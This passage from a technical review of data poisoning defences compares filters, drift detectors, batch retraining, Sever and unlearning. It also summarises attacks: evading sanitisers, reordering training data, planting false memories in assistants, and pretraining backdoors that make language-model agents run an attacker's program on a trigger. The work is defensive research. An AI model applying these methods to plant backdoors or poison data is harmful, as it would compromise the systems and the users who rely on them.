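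They compared the combined method with the slab filter alone on six datasets. At constant learning rates, the two performed about equally well on average. The combined method did better in several tests with a schedule that the software library scikit-learn calls "optimal". These are some of the results with a poison budget of 10%:

| Data and attack | Learning rate | Slab only | Slab and influence |
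| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits, direct attack | 0.01 | 97.7% | 97.9% |
| Handwritten digits, direct attack | 0.09 | 83.4% | 82.2% |
| Handwritten digits, direct attack | "Optimal" | 66.4% | 77.5% |
| Handwritten digits, Collinge's attack | "Optimal" | 58.4% | 92.2% |
| Banknotes, direct attack | 0.09 | 76.4% | 58.0% |
| Spam, Collinge's attack | "Optimal" | 71.8% | 68.9% |

The direct attack pushes the weights straight towards a target. The fourth row has the largest gain, but it is weak evidence of protection. Neither accuracy in that row changes between 5%, 10% and 15% poison, and Seetharaman and colleagues report that few or none of the poisoned inputs in this attack passed the slab filter. The combined method therefore probably improved learning under that schedule rather than resisting poison. The third row is better evidence because accuracy there fell as the amount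 of poison rose.

Nearly all the poisoned inputs from the direct attack passed the slab filter, because the attacker created them to fit inside its limits. Those limits still restrict how much harm an accepted input can do, but they were too loose to prevent the attack in this test. Accuracy on the digits with the slab filter fell from 97.7% to 83.4% as the learning rate rose from 0.01 to 0.09.

The filter also removed a lot of good data. It kept about 98% of clean inputs on the breast cancer records, but only 61% on the digits and 43% on a set of Australian credit applications. On a small artificial dataset with no attack, accuracy on the training data fell from 76% to 68% with the slab filter, and to 66% when the influence step was added. Altering an honest input also makes the model learn from an example that never occurred.

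### The need for a clean start

Every check that compares an input with a reference relies on that reference being sound. The slab and centroid filters need clean centroids, the agreement rule needs an accurate model, and a trial update needs a correct trusted set. Seetharaman and colleagues criticise an earlier defence for needing a trusted dataset, which operators may not have and attackers may tamper with. But their own method also needs clean data, because it computes its centroids and initial model from data collected before the stream begins.

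Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri tested attacks that corrupt the starting set. Their attack on the centroid filter adds examples that pull the centroid towards the average of all the data. In the word-count example, the spam centroid is 1.41 from the average email. Suppose the attacker adds one example for every five genuine spam emails, placed as far in the opposite direction as the norm limit of 3 allows. The centroid is then 0.68 from the average email and 0.74 from typical spam. Any distance limit that accepts typical spam now also accepts the average email, so the attacker can again use small inputs in every direction.

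In experiments with one poisoned example for every five clean ones in the starting set, the centroid filter failed completely on the film reviews and both image datasets. The slab filter held up better. The attacker tries to defeat it by turning the line between the two centroids, so that the filter measures distance in the wrong direction. Even then, some threshold on each dataset gave high accuracy, though an operator would need some clean data to find it.

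Pipeline faults can corrupt the reference too. Meta's system compares each day's statistics with an average of the previous seven days. If a fault goes unnoticed for a week, that average comes entirely from faulty data, so the fault looks normal. When engineers fix it, the first day of correct data may set off the alarm.

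## Telling corrupted data from a real change in the world

An alarm that detects change can go off when engineers repair a fault, because correct data can change as sharply as faulty data. Most definitions of drift have the same limitation. Barboza (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, points out that they describe a change in the combined distribution of inputs and labels without distinguishing which part of the process behind the data has changed. A burst of false spam reports and a new kind of spam both fit such a definition, but the filter should learn from the new spam and ignore the false reports.

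### When two causes produce the same inputs

Suppose a spam filter treats the word "parcel" as harmless, and one morning 300 users report emails containing it as spam. A spammer may have started to send fake delivery notices, or a courier's competitor may have got 300 accounts to report the courier's real notices. The filter records only which words an email contains, so it can't distinguish a good imitation from a real notice. If the words, labels and times are identical in both cases, any rule that uses only those records must treat the two cases alike, so it can't learn to catch the new spam without also learning from the false reports.

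Scoring inputs by surprise, meaning how improbable they are under the current model, is a rule of this kind. It also discards information, because it reduces the whole email to one number. If the fake notices contain an unusual link, a filter that reads links could distinguish them from real ones, but the surprise score may be the same for both.

Real causes often produce overlapping inputs instead of identical ones. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, prove a limit for this case. They study assistants that save notes about a user and must decide whether a new statement is a real change of mind or planted text. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that real changes and attacks give to anything the rule can observe. Against the attacker who imitates real changes most closely,

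share of false claims accepted + share of true changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ

Suppose a rule sees only whether a claim came from the user or from a document, and 90% of real changes come from the user. If an attacker can get 60% of false claims into the user's own messages, δ is 0.3, and the two error rates add up to at least 0.7. A rule that accepts every claim from the user and rejects every claim from a document reaches that minimum, since it accepts 60% of the false claims and rejects 10% of the true ones. A different threshold can trade one error for the other but can't lower the sum.

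More data doesn't necessarily help, as van Erven and colleagues' example of two opposing groups of inputs showed. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) presents a proof by Kearns and Li in which an attacker makes the data stream look the same under two different sets of correct labels. Suppose the attacker controls 5% of the inputs, and one type of email makes up 5.3% of honest mail. The attacker always sends that type with the wrong label. Correctly labeled examples of it are then 5% of the stream (5.3% of the remaining 95%), and mislabeled ones are also 5%. The filter receives equal numbers of "spam" and "not spam" labels whichever is correct, so in one of the two cases it gets all of this mail wrong. When a share ε of the data is corrupted, the lowest error a deterministic rule can guarantee is ε/(1 − ε), according to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious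 noise?* (2025).

The proof also indicates that an attacker with few accounts can create such a tie only on rare words, small senders or subjects that hardly anyone else reports. If the targeted type made up 30% of honest mail, honest labels would heavily outnumber the false ones.

### A sensor and a newsletter

A temperature sensor on a machine normally reads about 20, then starts to read 68. The machine may have heated up to 68°C, or someone may have switched the sensor to Fahrenheit, where 20°C is 68°F. One reading isn't enough to tell which happened, but a longer record might be. If the temperature used to vary by 5°C over a day, the same variation is 9 degrees in Fahrenheit. The two causes produce different inputs in this example, although a surprise score may still not reflect the difference.

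Even if the operator identifies the fault, ignoring it may be the wrong response. If the sensor keeps reporting in Fahrenheit, a model that predicts breakdowns from its readings will stay wrong unless it adapts. If the model does adapt, repairing the sensor makes it wrong again, as in Meta's example of the app without sound. The best repair is to convert the readings, which requires knowing what caused the change as well as noticing it.

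Coordinated false reports are harder to recognise. Suppose 400 accounts report a weekly newsletter as spam, though its content hasn't changed. A rival may control the accounts, or the sender may have bought a list of addresses and started mailing people who never signed up, in which case the reports are correct. The newsletter reads the same either way, but a record of who signed up can distinguish the two cases. A patient rival can get around this check by signing the accounts up first, which makes their reports look like those of real subscribers.

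### What can break the tie, and what it costs

All these checks take time or leave some inputs unchecked. The average-tracking learner gives a rough estimate of how much error a delay adds. If it learns from a burst of 100 corrupted inputs, its summed error rises by 100D. If it instead stops updating for 200 inputs after any surprise, it avoids learning from the burst, but a real change of the same size adds an extra 200D because the learner stays wrong for 200 inputs longer. Waiting reduces the total error only if more than two thirds of surprises are bursts of corruption.

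#### Persistence

A short fault ends, while a real change usually continues, so the operator can wait to see which it is. The theory of quickest change detection looks for the shortest delay that keeps false alarms below a chosen rate, as *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains. Sargun and Koksal (2019), in *Separating an Outlier from a Change*, cite a limit that Lorden proved. If false alarms must be at least γ inputs apart on average, the best possible worst-case average delay is about

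log(γ)/I

for large γ. Here I measures how strongly each new input favours the new distribution over the old one, on average. Suppose the share of spam reports about a sender rises from 5% to 30%, and the operator accepts one false alarm per 10,000 reports. The delay is then about 28 reports. A rise from 5% to 10% takes about 450 reports to detect.

These delays protect against chance corruption but not against attackers. Sargun and Koksal's test relies on chance runs of odd data mostly resembling one another, so a run with a different pattern is more likely to be a real change. An attacker's inputs don't arise by chance, so the test may well classify them as a real change. Waiting to see whether odd data persists can separate a short burst from drift, but it can't separate steady contamination from drift, so an attacker only has to continue for longer than the operator waits.

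#### The source's record

An operator can give more weight to accounts whose past reports proved correct, but the model then learns little from new users at first because they have no record. Hossain and colleagues measured a similar trade-off in 480 test conversations with simulated users. A memory that favoured recent statements accepted 85.7% of genuine changes, but attacks on it succeeded 51.6% of the time. A rule based on the source lowered the attack success rate to 20.0% but accepted only 74.1% of genuine changes.

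Their own system, CAPTURE, also uses the history of the conversation. It accepted 83.5% of genuine changes, and attacks succeeded 11.5% of the time. When an attacker had the system's weights and adapted to them, the success rate rose to 24.7%, making CAPTURE slightly less secure than the source rule. In about half of the successful attacks on CAPTURE, the user had pasted in text from a document where the attacker had planted it, so the false claim came from a trusted source. Attackers can also build up a good record with honest reports before they send false ones.

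#### Independent confirmation

An operator can check a report by asking other people who received the same email. If attackers control 5% of accounts and the operator asks three recipients chosen at random, the chance that attackers control all three is about 0.01%. If the operator instead accepts the first three matching reports, an attacker can supply all of them. Who chooses the recipients therefore matters more than how many confirm the report. This check can't cover an email with only one recipient, and it is slow for a small newsletter.

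CAPTURE quarantines some uncertain claims so that they can't affect its answers. It deletes them after about 14 days unless something confirms them. An attacker might be able to confirm a claim by planting it twice within that period.

#### Delayed true labels

Some predictions can eventually be checked against an outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. An operator can train only on these outcomes and ignore quicker signals, but the model may then be months behind a real change. The outcomes are also incomplete, because a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Fraudsters can imitate good outcomes by repaying several small loans before defaulting on a large one.

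#### Human checks

Staff can read the emails behind a surprising set of reports, but only a small number of them. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) considers a system that sends people the files that have drifted furthest from its training data. In most of the experiments, people inspect 500 files. One of the two collections has 6,212 new files, so about 92% go uninspected, and an attacker tries to keep malware among those.

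Inspection can also fail when the reviewer labels the data correctly. Yang and colleagues consider attackers who plant a backdoor by adding its trigger to harmless files. The reviewer labels these files harmless, but the model may learn to accept malware that carries the trigger.

Sometimes the system can ask the user directly. CAPTURE does this when it is too uncertain about what to do with a claim, at most about once in twelve interactions. Hossain and colleagues prove that asking is worthwhile if the penalty assigned to a question plus the chance of a wrong answer is lower than the error rate without asking. This works for users' preferences, which they know best, but asking a dishonest account whether its spam report is true would achieve nothing.

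### A drift detector for poisoned streams

A standard drift detector usually monitors a classifier's errors or the statistics of its inputs. When a change in these reaches a warning level, the detector starts storing recent inputs. If the change grows large enough, the detector replaces the classifier with one trained on the stored inputs. If false reports caused the warning, the new classifier may learn mostly from them, so the detector can make the attack worse.

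An ordinary drift detector also doesn't reliably identify poisoned samples. *Online AutoML* (2026) compared the alarms of EDDM, which tracks the distance between a classifier's errors, with the positions of poisoned samples. No alarm coincided with a flipped label. In one test with injected noise, one of 24 alarms coincided with a poisoned sample. The comparison is strict because an attack might cause an alarm several inputs later, which would not count as a match.

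Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, designed a detector to follow real drift and resist attacks. It is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns a compressed description of its data and can rebuild inputs from it. The detector reads the stream in batches of 25 to 100 inputs:

1. It rebuilds each input and its label from the compressed description and measures the error. Inputs unlike the earlier data give larger errors.
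2. It averages the error over the batch and fits a straight line to the recent averages to find their trend.
3. It tests whether the previous trend helps to predict the new one. If it doesn't, the detector signals drift.

The detector also learns from each batch, so poisoned inputs could gradually change its description of normal data. Two additions reduce this risk. One limits the influence of inputs with extreme losses on each update. The other models the noise in each feature and can switch off features that appear corrupted.

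The detector uses no data from outside the stream, so it can separate attacks from drift only if the two look different within it. Korycki and Krawczyk explicitly assume that real drift becomes increasingly common as the stream continues, while attacks may be periodic and usually make up a small share of the inputs.

They tested the detector on 12 streams, six of them artificial, each with 1 million to 9.6 million inputs. No real benchmark of such attacks existed, so they added their own attacks to the streams. One attack gave random wrong labels to 5% to 25% of inputs. The other inserted 10 to 100 false "concepts", each a coherent group of 250 artificial inputs. They compared their detector with five standard ones, all paired with the same type of classifier.

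The new detector ranked first on every stream under both attacks, including when only 5% to 30% of inputs had labels. Accuracy didn't drop sharply even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With enough false concepts, all five standard detectors left the classifier doing worse than random guessing. Without its two additions, the new detector was only slightly better than the standard ones. The size of its advantage is harder to judge because the results tables treat higher values of the main robustness score as better, while the score's formula gives higher values for greater losses.

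The attacks also fitted the assumption closely. A hundred false concepts contain 25,000 inputs, at most about 2.5% of any stream, and random wrong labels don't push the classifier in a consistent direction. Korycki and Krawczyk didn't test an attacker who knew how the detector worked, or one who kept a single false concept going for as long as real drift would last. Under the same assumption, the detector might mistake a real change for an attack if the change was brief or affected few people.

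They also describe an attack on human checks. When labels are expensive, a system usually asks experts to label the inputs that seem most informative. False inputs that look like a new concept can therefore be sent to the experts, who lose time on them even if they recognise every one as false.

### Requiring evidence before learning

The October 2026 experiments by Metales and Grabenheinrich on learning from surprising claims come close to directly testing the argument about identical inputs. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. All three learned through LoRA, which left their original weights fixed.

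The stream contained 400 true facts about invented people, which no model could already know. In the main comparisons, it also had 171 lies, about half of them about invented people and half about real facts that the model knew. Metales and Grabenheinrich added 100 legitimate updates, which also contradicted facts the model knew but were true within the experiment. They compared several gates, or tests that a claim must pass:

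- The surprise gate accepts claims that the current model finds improbable.
- The prior-conflict gate asks the original model for its own answer and holds back a claim that is far less probable. At the chosen threshold, each fragment of the claimed answer is about 400 times less probable on average.
- A judge, simulated or a separate language model, decides whether the claim is true.
- The evidence route lets a held-back claim through if a trusted source states the same thing.

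The prior-conflict gate held back 77% of lies about known facts and 75% of legitimate updates. Its score ranked a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen update 53% of the time, where chance is 50%. The gate could usually separate those lies from new facts about invented people, but only because the new facts contradicted nothing.

These are the results for the smallest model, with a simulated judge that was right 90% of the time and trusted sources for half the claims:

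| Gates | Lies about known facts believed | Legitimate updates learned | New facts learned | Lies per 1,000 claims learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surprise only | 100% | 99% | 77% | 257 |
| Surprise and judge | 18% | 90% | 81% | 44 |
| Surprise, judge and prior conflict | 7% | 24% | 60% | 32 |
| All of these, with the evidence route | 9% | 62% | 72% | 24 |

The prior-conflict gate blocked most of the remaining lies about known facts, but also most of the updates. The evidence route recovered many of the updates because it used information from outside the claim. The other two models gave similar results.

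Real judges were stricter than the simulated one. Phi4, a language model with 14 billion parameters, accepted 5.9% of lies about known facts and none of the new facts that lacked a source. It also accepted only 30% of legitimate updates from a trusted source, even though it was told that the source was correct. A judge that relies on its prior knowledge therefore has much the same weakness as the prior-conflict gate.

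Metales and Grabenheinrich expected their main protection to be a regression test, which undid an update if the model got worse on unrelated facts. With a judge that was right 70% of the time, the test undid about 38 updates per run. The share of lies among the learned claims fell only from 15.3% to 14.7%, because a lie about one fact hardly affects the answers to unrelated questions. The share of new facts learned fell from 67% to 40%.

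The evidence route depends on sources that attackers can't fake. When an attacker planted matching sources for 30% of the lies about known facts, lies rose to 65 per 1,000 learned claims, compared with 41 for the judge without the other protections. When 30% of the sourced updates came with an outdated source that still gave the former fact, no extra lies got in, but the share of updates learned fell from 63% to 48%.

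About 23% of lies about known facts passed the prior-conflict gate, and an attacker with a copy of the original model can identify those lies and submit only them. With phi4 as the judge, this selection raised a submitted lie's chance of passing both gates from 2.6% to 11.5%. Metales and Grabenheinrich did not test attackers who also chose lies to fool the judge, and they say that their results do not guarantee safety.

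They also note that the models were small and the claims were single facts, not instructions or longer arguments. About 180 claims per run were still held back even with the evidence route, and they didn't measure how much work it would take to review these claims. None of the gates could handle a true, unsourced claim about something unfamiliar, because the judges rejected it and the original model had no belief to compare it with. For these claims, they propose a temporary memory that the operator can erase. A claim would enter the weights only after enough independent chains of sources had confirmed it, with copies of one source counted once. They have not yet tested this.

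## What retraining in batches removes and what it keeps

A gate on a live stream must accept or reject each input on the evidence available at the time. An operator who stores the inputs and periodically retrains the model can reconsider those decisions. But retraining has four effects, and only outlier detection and deletion remove the influence of corrupted inputs from the model.

| Effect | What happens to a corrupted input | What the effect depends on |
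| --- | --- | --- |
| Dilution | It stays, with less weight | A large set of data |
| Random order | It stays, at a position the attacker didn't choose | Sampling that really is random |
| Outlier detection across the whole set | It goes, if it stands out | Corrupted inputs that are few and unlike the clean ones |
| Deletion | It goes, once someone identifies it | Good records, and a fit that starts from clean weights |

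### Dilution

Suppose an operator replaces the average-tracking learner with a plain average of the last 10,000 inputs, recalculated after each new one. All the inputs are clean except for 100 in a row that pull the average towards D. Once all 100 are in the window, the average is off by 0.01D. The error stays at that level until the burst starts to leave the window, then falls to zero. The squared error adds up to about 10,000 × (0.01D)², or D². The online learner at η = 0.01 accumulates 36.9D² from the same burst, so batch fitting appears to reduce the total squared error by a factor of about 37.

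That comparison is between a window of 10,000 inputs and an online learner with a memory of about 100. A fairer test would match the average age of the data, which is about 5,000 inputs in the window and about 1/η inputs in the online learner. The matching learning rate is therefore η = 0.0002.

| | Online, η = 0.01 | Online, η = 0.0002 | Average of last 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest error from the burst | 0.63D | 0.020D | 0.010D |
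| Error summed over all steps | 100D | 100D | 100D |
| Squared error summed over all steps | 36.9D² | 0.99D² | 1.00D² |
| Error left after 10,000 clean inputs | practically 0 | 0.003D | 0 |
| Inputs needed to absorb half of a real change | 69 | 3,466 | 5,000 |

Batch fitting loses its advantage when the online learner has an equally long memory. For a burst of n inputs that is short compared with the memory, the summed squared error is about n²D²/W for a window of W inputs and n²ηD²/2 for the online learner, and these are equal when η = 2/W. The long memory dilutes the burst in both methods, but it also makes the model slow to learn from real changes. If the correct value moves by D, the summed error is about 5,000D for both long-memory learners, compared with 99D for an online learner at η = 0.01.

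The largest error of the model retrained on a window is half that of the online learner. The burst leaves the window completely after 10,000 inputs, while the online learner keeps a small trace of it. Neither method dilutes steady contamination, because a longer window contains the same share of corrupted inputs.

The harm also may not shrink as fast as in this example, where cutting the corrupted share to a tenth cuts the squared error to a hundredth. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* proves that the same rule holds for a wide class of smooth problems, in which the weights move in proportion to the corrupted share ε and the extra loss on clean data grows with ε². But in the paper's experiments with language models trained on different shares of poison, the extra loss followed a non-integer power of ε, which the smooth theory doesn't allow.

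Their proposed explanation is that rare examples carry much of the useful information, so a learner that limits the influence of extreme examples to keep out poison also loses some of it. In one setting of their model, diluting the poison tenfold cuts the extra error only tenfold if data is plentiful, and only about threefold if the number of weights grows along with the data.

### Control over the order

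An attacker who poisons a data stream can time the corruption for when the model is most vulnerable. Retraining on the stored data in random order removes the effect of that timing but keeps the poisoned examples. At a constant learning rate, late corruption shifts the final model much further than early corruption. Shuffling produces a shift between the two, so it reduces the harm from a well-timed attack but increases the harm from a badly timed one.

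Shuffling may strengthen some backdoors. In fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues, the attack worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the data, and its effect mostly faded when they came early. An online learner might also forget an early attack, but if the operator keeps the data and reshuffles it for each new fit, the same examples could implant the backdoor again each time.

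Random order also protects the model only if nobody can tamper with the order. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who controls the software or disk that delivers stored data to the training program. Without adding or altering any data, the attacker trains a rough copy of the model on the data as it passes, uses the copy to estimate the loss on each example, and then sorts the examples by loss.

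To see why sorting matters, start from weights θ and take one gradient step on each of N batches. To a good approximation, the result is

θ − η × (sum of the N gradients at θ) + η² × (a term that depends on the order)

The middle sum is the same for every order. The last term arises because each step changes the point at which the model calculates later gradients, and the attacker tries to make this term hinder learning.

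On the CIFAR-10 photographs, a normally trained network reached 90.5% accuracy. When the attacker only reordered whole batches, accuracy was between 78% and 80%. When the attacker also regrouped the images into new batches by loss, the network's best accuracy was only 26% to 31%. It reached this during the first pass through the data, while the attacker was still collecting losses, and later versions were little more accurate than random guessing. On a set of news articles, reordering whole batches made almost no difference to accuracy, while regrouping lowered it by 2 to 34 percentage points.

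Shumailov and colleagues also planted a backdoor by filling batches with genuine images whose combined gradient resembled that of poisoned ones. The backdoor worked 68% of the time on average for an attacker who couldn't see the model, compared with 99% for one planted with ordinary poisoned images.

A spammer with a few hundred accounts doesn't have the access needed to reorder the training data, but a fault in the sampling code could also leave the data badly ordered. According to Shumailov and colleagues, engineers rarely test whether the sampling is random. An operator could use a secret random seed to set the order, record that order, and check that the batches reaching the training program match it.

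### Poison that survives batch training

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) is the best-known evidence against relying on batch training and data filtering. The defender has the whole dataset, removes the most unusual examples in each class, and fits a linear classifier to the rest. The attacker adds poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data. The attack raised the error rate of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% on emails from the energy company Enron, and that of a classifier separating positive from negative film reviews from 12% to 29%.

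The attacks got past five kinds of filter, including the centroid and slab filters, which were fitted here to clean and poisoned data together instead of a clean starting set. Another filter removed examples far from their five nearest neighbours. An attacker can defeat it by putting at least six copies of a poisoned example in the same place, because each copy then has five neighbours at distance zero.

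When a few points couldn't distort a filter so easily, Koh and colleagues calculated the most damaging examples it would still accept. To get past filters that remove examples with a high loss, they first chose weights that fit the training data well but do badly on new data, then created poison that leads the classifier to those weights. Once the classifier has learned them, the poison has a low loss and looks normal.

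This attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, which is more than most real attackers know. Koh and colleagues conclude that anomaly detectors suit independent errors, such as random noise, but that a defence against poisoning has to account for coordinated points. They also warn that a stronger penalty on large weights can make a classifier more vulnerable, even though it limits the effect of any single example. The penalty σ in Bose and colleagues' online classifier may therefore not be a safe defence for a batch learner.

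#### A near-constant number of documents

Language models train on far larger datasets, which should dilute poisoned data heavily. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

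A hundred poisoned documents were too few to install the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. This dilution of more than twentyfold made no clear difference to the backdoor, although it would have cut the shift in an average by the same factor. Larger models might learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution, but model size can't be the whole explanation, because the models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters gave similar results when they trained on half or double the usual amount of text. Another possible reason is that clean text never contains the trigger, so more of it does little to contradict what the model learned from the poison.

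Anthropic limits the claim to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. In related tests, further training also weakened the backdoors. Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch to German on a trigger, then almost eliminated the switching with a short course of training on German questions with English answers.

#### Later results

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and more extensive clean training afterwards. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into assistants that run commands on a user's computer. The poisoned data trained the models to download and run an attacker's program when a request mentioned certain ordinary-looking file paths.

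With 32 attempts at each request, the largest finished model did this at least once for 92.7% of requests, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% for the two smaller models. On general tests taken before the clean training, the largest models scored 58.5% with poisoned training data and 58.3% without it, so those scores did not reveal the poisoning.

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, Hu and colleagues used 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times as many as in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. Hu and colleagues' attack still had some success at one poisoned token in 200,000, or 500,000 poisoned tokens in all. But the results don't establish that one fixed number of documents is enough for every behaviour, and the success rate with a rare string of symbols as the trigger was only 10.5%.

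Poison meant to change a model's opinions seems easier to dilute. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how often a model preferred one of two named entities after its training data included planted public comments. In a small model with 65 million parameters, the preference rose by 18.6 percentage points when poison made up 0.1% of tokens, 9.5 points at 0.01%, and 3.0 points at 0.001%. Diluting the poison a hundredfold therefore cut the effect about sixfold, which is more than the gibberish backdoor would suggest but much less than if the effect were proportional to the poison's share of the data.

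The two 2026 papers report opposite effects of model size. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, the propaganda effect kept about 40% of its strength in the smallest model but less than 15% in models of around a billion parameters. Hu and colleagues found that backdoors persisted more in larger models. The planted behaviours and the later training both differed, so it isn't clear which explains the opposite results. In both papers, fitting the model to a large fixed dataset didn't remove the poison by itself.

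### Finding outliers across the whole set

A filter on a stream checks one input or a small batch at a time, but a filter on a stored set can look for patterns shared by many inputs. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) use this in *Sever* to make batch fitting more robust. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts defences by whether they act before, during or after training, and cites work by Diakonikolas and colleagues among those that act during training.

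Sever relies on the fact that poison can move a fitted model far only if its gradients are large and point in a similar direction. It works as follows:

1. Fit the model to all the data in the usual way.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss on each example at the fitted weights, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most.
4. Score each example by the square of its gradient's length along that direction, and remove the examples with the highest scores.
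5. Fit the model again to what is left, and repeat.

A made-up case shows why the direction matters. Suppose each gradient has 1,000 components, which vary independently among clean examples with a standard deviation of 1. A clean gradient is then typically 31.6 from the centre, give or take 0.7. Suppose also that 5% of the examples are poison, with the same variation plus a shift of 5 in one shared direction. A poisoned gradient is about 32.0 from the centre, so a filter that measures only distance can't separate the two groups. But the variance of the whole set in the shared direction is about 2.2 instead of 1, which lets Sever find that direction, along which the poison is centred five standard deviations from the clean examples.

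Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on the Enron emails with attacks that Koh and colleagues had developed. With 1% poison, the error rate under the worst attack was 7.3% with Sever and 13.4% to 20.5% with other filters, compared with 3% for clean data. With 3% poison, the worst error was 13.5% after two rounds of removal. Sever had missed some poisoned emails because the classifier got them right by a safe margin, so their gradient was zero. They began to affect the weights only after Sever had removed others. A third round reduced the error to 7.4% or less for the six attacks that had done the most damage.

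#### What Sever assumes

Sever's guarantee requires the standard deviation of the clean gradients to be at most σ in every direction. If a share ε of the data is corrupted, Sever finds weights at which the true average gradient is of order σ√ε or less, plus any error left by the ordinary fitting method. This bound doesn't grow with the number of weights, but the σ√ε term shrinks slowly as ε falls, and halving it requires cutting the corrupted share to a quarter.

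Diakonikolas and colleagues acknowledge that real data often breaks the assumption, because clean gradients may vary a great deal in a few directions. Poison in one of those directions is hard to detect. A small group of honest users with unusual mail could also produce gradients that point the same way, and Sever might remove them. Sever also can't correct sincere but misleading feedback, since a bias that affects every rating equally creates no outliers.

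The method is also poorly suited to very rare backdoors. A group that makes up a share ε of the data adds about ε × shift² to the variance in the direction of its shift. The poisoned share for Souly and colleagues' largest model was 0.00016%, so the shift would have to be about 790 standard deviations to double that variance. The guarantee also covers only the average loss, which a backdoor can leave almost unchanged. The simplified version used in the experiments removes a fixed share of examples, so the operator needs to know roughly how much of the data is poisoned.

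The method can in principle work with neural networks, but the experiments used only linear models. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri point out in their work on stream filters that a method of this kind needs the data in advance. An online learner that discards its inputs therefore can't use it.

### Deleting inputs later found to be bad

An operator can delete corrupted inputs that look normal if a confession, a bug report or a police investigation reveals that they were false. In the window of 10,000 inputs, deleting all 100 corrupted ones and recalculating the average brings the error to exactly zero. Deletion works equally well on steady contamination if the operator can identify it.

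The operator usually finds only some of the bad inputs. If 20 of the 100 remain, the average is still off by 0.002D, so removing 80% of the poison removes about 80% of the error. A backdoor may not weaken in proportion. If an attacker planted 500 documents like those Souly and colleagues used, and the operator deleted half, the remaining 250 would probably be enough to restore the backdoor at the next retraining.

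Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, make the same point about retraining from scratch, which many researchers regard as the gold standard for removing data. If some of the poison remains unidentified, the new model learns the trigger again. They instead alter the weights of the trained model, using the known poison as a guide to the rest. This repair lowered accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the method they built on.

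Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to cancel the effect of particular data. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes the ideal result as a model equivalent to one retrained from scratch without the data. This takes one subtraction for a plain average but is harder for a network, because every later gradient depended on weights that the bad input had already changed.

*MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on image classifiers when the operator knows exactly which examples are poison. Success varied considerably with the type and setting of the attack. One method kept the classifier accurate when removing 2,500 false labels, but not when removing 5,000.

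Attackers can also target the deletion process. *Hard to Forget* (2021) considers users who submit carefully chosen data and then ask the operator to erase it, as privacy law may entitle them to do. Some unlearning methods take longer for certain inputs, so these requests can use up the computing time the method was supposed to save.

#### What the operator has to record

To retrain without the bad inputs, an operator must be able to find them, trace their effects, and repeat the training, which requires more than a copy of the data.

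| Record | Why deletion needs it |
| --- | --- |
| Each input and label exactly as the model received them | The fault may be in the conversion, not in the original email |
| The source, arrival time and software version | One bad input can then lead to others from the same account or faulty release |
| Which model versions trained on each input | The operator has to know which versions to withdraw |
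| The starting weights, settings and data order of each run | A repeat run should differ only in the deleted inputs |
| Which model version made each prediction | A damaged model influences the feedback it receives |
| A permanent list of deleted inputs | A backup could otherwise bring them back |

When operators delete poisoned data, they may easily overlook feedback that the damaged model influenced. According to *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024), poison may already have affected a model by the time anyone identifies the attack. Suppose a spam filter treats unopened mail as a sign of spam, and false reports cause it to send a newsletter to the spam folder for a month. Subscribers don't open the newsletter because they don't see it. If the operator deletes the false reports but keeps that month's record of unopened mail, the retrained filter still learns that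 the newsletter is unwanted.

Retraining has to start from random weights or from a version saved before the first bad input arrived, because the current weights are still affected by the bad data. An operator who doesn't know when the attack began can't be sure that any saved version is clean.

### Computing time and delay

Full retraining takes a lot of compute because the operator has to process all the good data again to remove a little bad data. To remove the 420,000 poisoned tokens from Souly and colleagues' largest model, an operator would have to repeat the training on the other 260 billion tokens.

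Regular refits take more computation when their windows overlap more. If an operator refits a model on the last 10,000 inputs after every 1,000 arrivals, and each fit makes five passes through the data, the model processes each input 50 times, compared with once for an online learner. Three rounds of removal with Sever require four fits instead of one, which raises the count to about 200.

Waiting for the next refit also makes the model out of date. When the model is an average, its total error after a real change of size D is D multiplied by the average age of the data behind the deployed version. That age is about 5,000 inputs if the operator recalculates the average of the last 10,000 inputs after every arrival. Refitting only once every 10,000 arrivals raises the age to about 10,000. If another 1,000 inputs arrive while engineers train and test each version, it rises to about 11,000.

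A shorter window would reduce the delay but dilute the burst less. With 1,000 inputs in the window, the burst of 100 moves the average by 0.1D, and the summed squared error rises from about 1D² to 9.7D².

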